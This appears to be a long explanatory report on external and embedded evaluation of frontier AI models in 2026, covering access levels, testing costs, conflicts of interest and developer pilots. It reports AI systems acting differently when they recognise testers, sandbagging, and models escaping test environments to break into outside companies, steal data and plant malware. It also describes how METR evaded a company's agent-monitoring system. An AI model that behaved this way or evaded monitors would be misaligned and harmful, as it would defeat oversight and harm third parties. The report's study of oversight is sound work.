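In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that changing who a model believed it was talking to could change its behaviour, even when the task stayed the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies, and their reasoning became longer and more critical. An in-house tester whose identity is visible to the model may therefore see better behaviour than a customer would. Using an outside tester won't solve this if the model recognises her as an evaluator. Krywko reports that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

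Outside involvement has also led to security breaches. According to Fortune (2026), a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment for Anthropic's models to the internet, and the models broke into three outside companies, stealing data from one and planting malware in another. Nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found the break-ins months later, when it reviewed its own records after a disclosure by OpenAI. The episode supports both the worry about security and the claim that insiders are sometimes better placed to find a failure, though here the insiders had the evidence for months before they looked at it.

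Finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports containing 1,120 findings, 179 of which met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They looked for a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access that the company publicly attributed to the finding.

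The true rate of repair could be higher, because a developer that quietly fixes a fault counts as not having responded, and developers have reasons to keep quiet about security fixes. But outside testers can't rely on unannounced repairs, so the lack of public responses is a problem even if many of the faults are gone. Government action was also rare. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

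### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, robustness testing examines the same safety claim with different methods, and supplementation provides expertise or staff the developer lacks.

Suppose the shop reports that its assistant gave away the staff code in six of twenty conversations. An outsider could rerun the test with the same attacking model and settings, which the Forum calls replication. They could also do a methodology review, such as checking whether the judge counts it as a leak when the assistant confirms a guessed code, or a holistic review, which would examine whether the evidence justifies the shop's decision to keep the assistant online. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is closest to a holistic review, because Anthropic had presented an argument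 about risk as well as test results.

Each kind of confirmation misses some problems. Replication can repeat the original test's bad assumptions. A methodology review can find those assumptions, but it won't reveal that the software crashed halfway through the test. A holistic review can detect a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but it may rely on documents that describe how a safeguard should work and contain little information about how well it works.

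To test robustness, a developer can hire an experienced attacker and let her choose her own approach. Scale AI's test of Cygnet worked this way, as did the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. A developer that has passed only confirmation tests knows that its results are repeatable, but not whether its model can withstand attacks that those tests didn't include.

For supplementation, the shop might ask a payment fraud specialist to help write its test goals. This can greatly improve the test, but the specialist is working as part of the shop's team, so a company that lists such help as independent verification is claiming too much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Whether that evidence is independent depends on which of the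 three jobs the outsider did.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. A higher level means the audit's conclusion is more reliable, even if that conclusion is that the developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several model versions, filters that can be switched off, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment |
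| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access inside the model, internal records, staff interviews | Careless practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and records, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
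| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; compromised hardware suppliers |

At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They expected the two highest levels to cost several million dollars a year and considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

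Higher levels cover more of the company because a sound test of one system can mislead readers about its other systems. For example, a developer might submit its best-behaved public model to an auditor while selling a less protected version to a business partner.

The levels combine several things that a buyer may want to know separately. An AAL-2 auditor could spend months on records and interviews and learn less about the shop's chatbot than a skilled attacker would in a week. AAL-1's description includes "limited red-teaming", which could mean ten conversations or ten thousand, so the shop should ask for the attack budget as well as the level. It would still have to test its own assistant, since an audit of the developer doesn't cover the shop's system prompt or discount code.

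### When the audit covers the wrong risks

Auditors can examine a system in depth and still investigate the wrong question. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public.

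The organisation's example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Auditors could do everything such a law requires, without any influence from the employer, and still hardly help job applicants.

The warning about protecting companies also applies to the proposal for assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues list evidence for use in court as one benefit of an audit to developers. A company that passed a rigorous audit may deserve that benefit, but a certificate from a superficial audit could help a company defend itself against people its product had harmed.

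Scope also determines whether anyone examines the long, distressing conversations in which chatbots have failed vulnerable users. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm, but according to their comparison, California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave these risks out. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws could therefore skip these conversations entirely.

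## The access outside testers need and receive

To learn how a chatbot treats a distressed person over several hundred messages, a tester needs a lot of time with one fixed version of the product. Auditing whether the developer acts on such conversations requires access to its records and to staff who can explain them. Outside testers have usually had little of either kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

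### What each kind of access can show

Suppose an outsider is testing the model behind the shop's assistant. What she can conclude depends on what the developer lets her use.

| Access | What she can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | A customer could cause this failure today | Which part of the product stopped the other attacks |
| Interface with the filters off | How often the model itself fails | How the complete product behaves |
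| Version without refusal training | What the model could do for someone who got past every refusal | How hard the refusals are to get past |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote that it recognised the test or held back on purpose | Reasons the model didn't write down |
| Model internals | How likely some rare replies are, and whether the model has hidden abilities | What the developer does with the model |
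| Documents and staff | Whether safeguards work in practice as the developer describes | Anything nobody recorded or mentioned |

Switching off the filters matters because a low failure rate can have different causes. Suppose the product leaks a code in 1 of every 500 attacked conversations. The model may leak in 10% of conversations while the filter misses only 2% of the leaks, or the model may leak in 0.2% of conversations with no working filter. In the first case, someone who learns to evade the filter will succeed fifty times as often. A tester who has only the public product can't tell the two cases apart.

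A version of a model without refusal training, often called a "helpful-only" model, answers every request, including harmful ones. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave biology experts helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and asked them to judge how much the models would help a novice. The released model's refusals hardly matter if the helpful-only version gives useless advice, but if the advice is good, safety depends on those refusals and on filters, which testers have to attack separately.

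Raw reasoning is the text that some models write while working out an answer. OpenAI let several outside organisations read it to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model that detects a test. Reading the reasoning can also help testers explain a refusal at turn six, since the model may have judged the request harmful or noticed that the messages were unlike a real customer's. Reasoning that never mentions a test is weaker evidence about whether the model detected one, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

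Access to a model's internals can replace a lot of repetition. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole reply of *n* tokens is the product of these:

P(reply | *h*) = P(*w*₁ | *h*) × P(*w*₂ | *h*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *h*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose when a customer guesses the staff code, the assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting its reply with "Correct". A tester who can only send messages would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the developer gives her the assistant's word probabilities, she can read the figure after a single request. This works only for short, known phrases. A harmful answer can take thousands of forms, so she would still have to collect replies to estimate the chance of getting one.

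Testers with access to a company's documents and staff can find faults that no conversation with a model would expose. In March 2026, an employee of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

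### The limits of black-box tests

Charnock and colleagues use *black-box* for access that lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, even if the filters are off or the raw reasoning is visible. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal numbers and the ability to train it further on the tester's own examples. *White-box* access covers all of the internals, including gradients, which show how a small change to each number would change the output. Brundage and colleagues instead put helpful-only models, further training, source code and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The term "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous on its own, so a report is more useful if it lists what the tester could do.

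*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, makes the best-known objection to relying only on inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it to support their claim that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). No tester can try every input, and each turn of a conversation multiplies the possibilities. With only ten sensible choices per turn, a five-turn conversation could still go 100,000 ways.

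The objection is strongest when a tester wants to rule out a failure. It matters less when she wants to show that one can happen, because a single transcript is enough. The shop's customers also have only black-box access, so a black-box test imitates them accurately. White-box access helps her find weaknesses before attackers do, and it is right for imitating someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

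Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, which they match to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail.

| Level | Model access | Information, with an example | When it might be suitable | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the system prompt | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
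| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the filters' thresholds | A large gain in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as the developer's own red-teaming transcripts | A release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" |

The names can be misleading because "best practice" is the lowest of the levels. The levels also combine things that a conversational tester may want separately. She has little use for gradients, but the developer's transcripts could save her weeks of repeating attacks the developer has already tried. She should read them only after her own first search, since comparing two independent searches helps estimate how many weaknesses both have missed.

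### Usage limits, stable versions and account bans

Long conversations use much more of a developer's service than single prompts do. Each request contains the full history, so the input grows with every turn. If the tester's messages average *a* tokens and the replies average *b*, the total input for a conversation of *T* turns is

*Ta* + (*a* + *b*)*T*(*T* − 1)/2

If each message is 100 tokens and each reply is 400, ten single prompts use 1,000 input tokens, while one ten-turn conversation uses 23,500. A 50-turn conversation uses 617,500, about 26 times as many as the ten-turn one. A usage limit that is ample for a benchmark may therefore allow very few long conversations.

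Limits on the number of requests can be just as restrictive. Suppose a tester wants to show that the failure rate on each of 20 goals is unlikely to exceed 1%. She needs about 300 independent conversations per goal without a failure, which at ten turns each comes to 60,000 requests. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, she would need 60 days. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on public products can prevent testers from getting statistically significant results.

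The model version has to stay the same during the test. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the tester has only 150 conversations per goal with each version, and finding no failures supports an upper limit of only 2% on each version's failure rate. Continued access to the old version also lets another team repeat the test and makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs. Developers sometimes supply more than one version. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for release. A tester with both can check whether a fault found in an early version remains in a final candidate.

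When a developer suspends an outside tester's account, the test results are incomplete. Suppose six of 100 conversations end in a failure and 30 end early because of suspensions. The failure rate is 6% of all conversations or about 9% of the 70 that weren't cut short, and neither figure shows what would have happened in the other 30. But suspensions are also a safeguard, so a tester who is exempt from them isn't testing the complete product. The developer could solve this by letting the tester continue and recording when it would have suspended the account. The same conversations would then show how often the model fails and how many of those failures suspensions would have prevented.

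### Time before release

Scale AI's human attackers had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful behaviours. The first attempts alone could take one person 120 hours, or 15 eight-hour days. That would fit into the 20 business days that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most model evaluations, but finishing in a week would require at least three people.

Testers have often had a week or less. Outside evaluators had one week to test Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's concerns about the time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the models, so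 its results may have understated the models' capabilities.

Extra time with a model doesn't help a tester much without suitable tests. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and published the results in June 2026. METR wanted a quick upper limit on the model's abilities but couldn't establish one because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. A longer evaluation would have helped mainly by giving METR time to write harder tasks.

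Some evidence becomes available only after release, too late to inform a company's decision to release the model. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak, and worried that the model had behaved better because it recognised Anthropic's alignment tests. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

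Longer testing periods can delay a release and occupy the developer's staff, and a model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version differs from the one customers get. But Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to find mostly obvious vulnerabilities in tests of three weeks or less, because evaluators seldom have time to design new methods or repeat failed runs.

By 2026, several evaluators thought testing just before release was too late for some risks, however many days they had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of the final version couldn't have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. METR's *Frontier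 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already assessed the AI agents in use inside participating companies rather than individual releases, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly.

### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to be careful about deeper access. A tester who can study the filters closely learns how to bypass them, and anyone who stole her notes would learn it too. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. Even token probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and structure. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

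Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. The stolen key gave access only to public models, but the theft of a key to an unreleased model without refusal training could have done much more damage.

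An access-risk matrix published in April 2026 by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, suggests that a developer can answer this objection by assessing the risk of each kind of access separately, rather than granting or refusing access as a whole. The risks and controls discussed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and by Charnock and colleagues fit the same approach.

| Access | Main risk | Possible control |
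|---|---|---|
| Interface for sending messages | Stolen keys or leaked attacks | Accounts that expire, encrypted storage of transcripts |
| Helpful-only model | Misuse by the tester or a thief | Staff vetting and logs of every request |
| Token probabilities | Clues to the model's size and structure | Limited queries through a monitored interface |
| Activations, gradients and weights | Theft of the model or tampering with it | Tools that keep the model on the developer's servers, or work on site |
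| Documents and staff | Trade secrets reaching a competitor | Company-owned devices and a waiting period before joining a rival |

On this view, the objection is weak against most conversational red-teaming, which needs high usage limits and a stable model version more than confidential information, but it is strongest against remote access to weights or helpful-only models.

Bringing testers into the developer's offices reduces some of these risks and increases others. The developer no longer has to send powerful credentials over the internet, and it can watch the testers work. But testers on site overhear conversations and may see systems they didn't come to examine. Other fields limit where outsiders work and what they can do there. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In patent cases, experts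 read source code on the owner's secured computers and can't take copies.

### The pledges of September 2026

In March, METR spent three weeks at Anthropic on the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they also had so many records to analyse that they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

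In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said Anthropic would do so on its own. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

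Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a working attack but is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, because publishing such a finding gives attackers nothing to use.

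Gyges (2026) was also sceptical of the promises, and argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR had too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away. The two do differ in authority, since a bank can't tell its regulator to leave. A voluntary evaluator can still find a fault and publish it, but it can't compel a repair or insist on staying.

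### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR's access had begun. METR has six employees in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, but it also decides what information falls into them.

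Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that outsiders will see this material and share their evidence and conclusions. The company wants evaluators who have expertise in testing advanced models and own no shares in Anthropic. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

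The new terms differ from those for earlier work. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, which they had agreed to before the announcement. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. A reader could trust the review because the reviewers disclosed what had happened, but the terms didn't guarantee that outcome.

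METR published its first results under deeper access on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help competing developers move faster.

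METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether that material mattered to its findings. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than silent removal, because readers know where they have to take METR's word. They still can't check METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible readings. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about those readings.

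The agreement did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. An outsider with only API access could have measured what the models could do, but would have had much less evidence about how they affected Anthropic's research.

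### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work as essential.

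Transluce's pilot is shorter, with six weeks of access from early December. Its staff will review whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and to record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations.

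These two agreements can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
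| Staff contact | Works in the offices with "employee-like" access | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Works on site; the listed access doesn't include interviews |
| Payment | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment to all outside assessors, some of whom decline | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
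| Redaction | Set categories, with no veto over findings | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | Anthropic decides what falls into a category; METR can disclose the effect of redactions | Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board safety committee |

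Transluce has the clearest route for complaints. It can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those findings.

The other two arrangements, with METR and Goodfire, have different aims. METR plans to examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR would set its own priorities and use saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement to stress-test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire will analyse model internals to help OpenAI observe and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some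 of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings may make the models safer, but they give the public less of an outside check than a report written for the public would.

These terms still give testers more freedom than OpenAI's standard contracts did a year earlier. According to excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, those contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing research. They also made the output of unreleased models and the contract terms themselves confidential. A tester under such a contract might have been unable to explain what had limited her work.

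### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Several critics objected that OpenAI had promised more than it delivered. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Von Arx as saying that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

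The rules on conversations with staff show why access matters. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. The rule protects readers from staff members' mistakes. But if the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

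OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for asking the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

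The reply defends starting small but doesn't show that the pilots meet Altman's September pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors well chosen, but concludes that the pilots fall short of the pledge. OpenAI may still fulfil it. The company and Transluce have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

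Anthropic's agreement comes closer to what Amodei promised, because METR has tools similar to those of internal risk teams and the arrangement is ongoing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets a higher standard than either company has shown it can meet. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and access to any further information an evaluator requests unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. Anthropic's extensive redactions in November suggest that detailed public reporting will be the hardest part to achieve. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

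### Which agreements include conversation testing

None of these five arrangements is mainly meant to measure how well a chatbot withstands a persistent user. Apollo's comes closest to red-teaming, because Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether strong red-teaming doesn't cause a model to undermine its developer's controls. That work could include long conversations, but its aim is to detect a model acting against its developer, whereas the shop's problem is a customer who talks the assistant into something.

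METR's work at OpenAI includes experiments to draw out misbehaviour, and METR also plans a test in which it would attack the monitor meant to catch that misbehaviour. Transluce can run some tests itself, but its main task is to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire studies model internals. At Anthropic, METR attacked a monitoring system in its March pilot and assessed the company's research practices in its November report.

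Outsiders who want to test conversations therefore still depend mostly on public products and API access, which come with usage limits and a risk of suspension. Embedded evaluators could add evidence that those testers can't get. For example, OpenAI has reported more than 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations about mental health. An evaluator with access to the underlying tests and a suitably protected sample of real conversations could check that figure, but none of OpenAI's four pilots has this as its announced task.

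## Money, conflicts of interest and legal risk

An outside tester who runs multi-turn tests through a public product has to pay for the experts, the messages and the judging, and the developer can still ban or sue them. A tester invited by the developer has more protection and is often paid, but usually on the developer's terms.

### What a sustained test costs

Suppose an outside group tests the model behind the shop's assistant on 20 goals. An attacking model holds 300 ten-turn conversations for each goal. If the tested model never fails in those 300, a failure rate above 1% for that goal is unlikely. Human experts make 240 attempts of 30 minutes each, the same workload as the first attempts in Scale AI's study. To check the judge, people label 600 of the automated conversations, spending five minutes on each. One person spends three weeks on the design and the report, as long as a METR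 employee spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring system.

The prices below are assumptions, because rates vary widely among models and experts. Experts cost $150 an hour, and every model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. As in the earlier example, the tester's messages average 100 tokens and the replies average 400. The attacking model rereads 500 tokens of instructions at each turn. The judge reads each finished conversation once, along with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and writes a 200-token verdict.

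| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 141 million tokens in, 24 million out | $1,305 |
| Attacking model | 165 million in, 6 million out | $975 |
| Judge | 36 million in, 1.2 million out | $210 |
| Expert attacks | 120 hours | $18,000 |
| Checking the judge | 50 hours | $7,500 |
| Design and report | 120 hours | $18,000 |
| Total | | $45,990 |

People account for about 95% of this budget, but longer conversations would increase the models' share. If the 6,000 automated conversations ran for 50 turns instead of ten, the models would cost about $42,000, almost as much as the people. Discounts for repeated input would lower that figure, and models that reason at length before answering would raise it.

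Crowdworkers would cost more than the ten-turn automated test. At the rates Anthropic paid in 2022, 6,000 conversations would cost $9,000 to $11,400 before review, and most of the conversations Anthropic paid for lasted only one to four turns.

The budget covers one version of one model and leaves out secure storage, legal advice and retests. Repeating the testing for 15 models, the number Cisco tested in 2026, would cost up to $690,000, or about $37,000 for the automated part alone. A group with a small grant will therefore be tempted to leave out the experts, who may be the only ones to find certain weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues estimated an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000.

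### How outsiders' resources compare with developers'

In a progress report from November 2025, the nonprofit METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. One of these was a new programme of regular risk assessments across the leading AI companies. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a single evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. The figures measure different things, since METR was describing what it could use and Anthropic what it expects to spend on building capacity, but Anthropic's averages at least $200 million a year, or at least 40 times what METR sought for one line of work.

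Developers also support testers in kind. METR says several AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens would cut the cost of the 50-turn test nearly in half. They would also let the developer decide how many conversations the group could afford, even without a formal limit on the test.

### Who could pay instead

| Payer | Main advantage | What the payer can influence |
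|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can provide money and access together | Who gets hired again, the scope and the size of the test |
| Philanthropy | Testers need no fee from the company they assess | Which risks and organisations receive money |
| Government | Can serve the public and draw on classified knowledge | Priorities and budgets, which can change with an election |
| Pooled levy | No developer has to hire its own tester | The levy's size and rules, through lobbying or a threat to leave |
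| Insurers | Lose money if they underestimate an insured risk | The scope, which may cover only insured losses |
| Customers | Want to know about the product they use | The scope, which may cover only their own product |

OpenAI has said it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results. This prevents the most obvious abuse, but an assessor may still hope for another contract.

Philanthropic funding avoids that problem but creates others. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the money and staff behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He finds that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, which fund evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, a member of the forum, previously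 advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked at a philanthropic funder.

Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that assessed those companies. His evidence establishes the connections but not that any of them changed a finding. METR has publicly disputed some of Anthropic's claims, which counts against the idea that it simply protects developers. A donor's influence over what evaluators study would be harder to detect. If donors care most about AI escaping human control, evaluators may study that carefully while nobody tests how a chatbot treats a lonely user over 300 messages.

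*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations. It argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, the company an evaluator is assessing offers him a job at four times his salary. Fuller disclosure and waiting periods could address much of this, and OpenAI included both in its November 2026 protocols. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because an evaluator who only fears not being invited back has nothing specific to disclose.

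Government money would make testers less dependent on developers and donors. But the Federation of American Scientists argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of US federal agencies. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect a fee from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each developer.

Each contributor to a pooled fund can still be important. If five developers paid equal shares, each would supply 20% of the fund, above the 10% or 15% that is often considered a threat to independence under auditing rules in other fields. Assigning auditors neutrally would matter more than pooling, because a developer then couldn't reward a friendly auditor with another contract. But if the fee is opt-in, the developer that expects the worst results has the most reason to stay out, unless customers or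 the law make membership worth having.

Insurers and businesses that use AI models have narrower interests. An insurer that covers the shop against fraudulent refunds has good reason to test how the assistant handles refunds, but little reason to test whether it encourages a customer's delusions. The shop would probably not spend $46,000 on testing to protect a staff discount code. A hundred shops using the same model could share the cost at $460 each, but each would save money by waiting for the others to pay.

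### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the partnership on 18 September. Accenture expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. This work is closer to conversational red-teaming than most of METR's work at Anthropic has been.

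The worry about dependence comes from Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore helps its clients adopt the product that its evaluators will assess.

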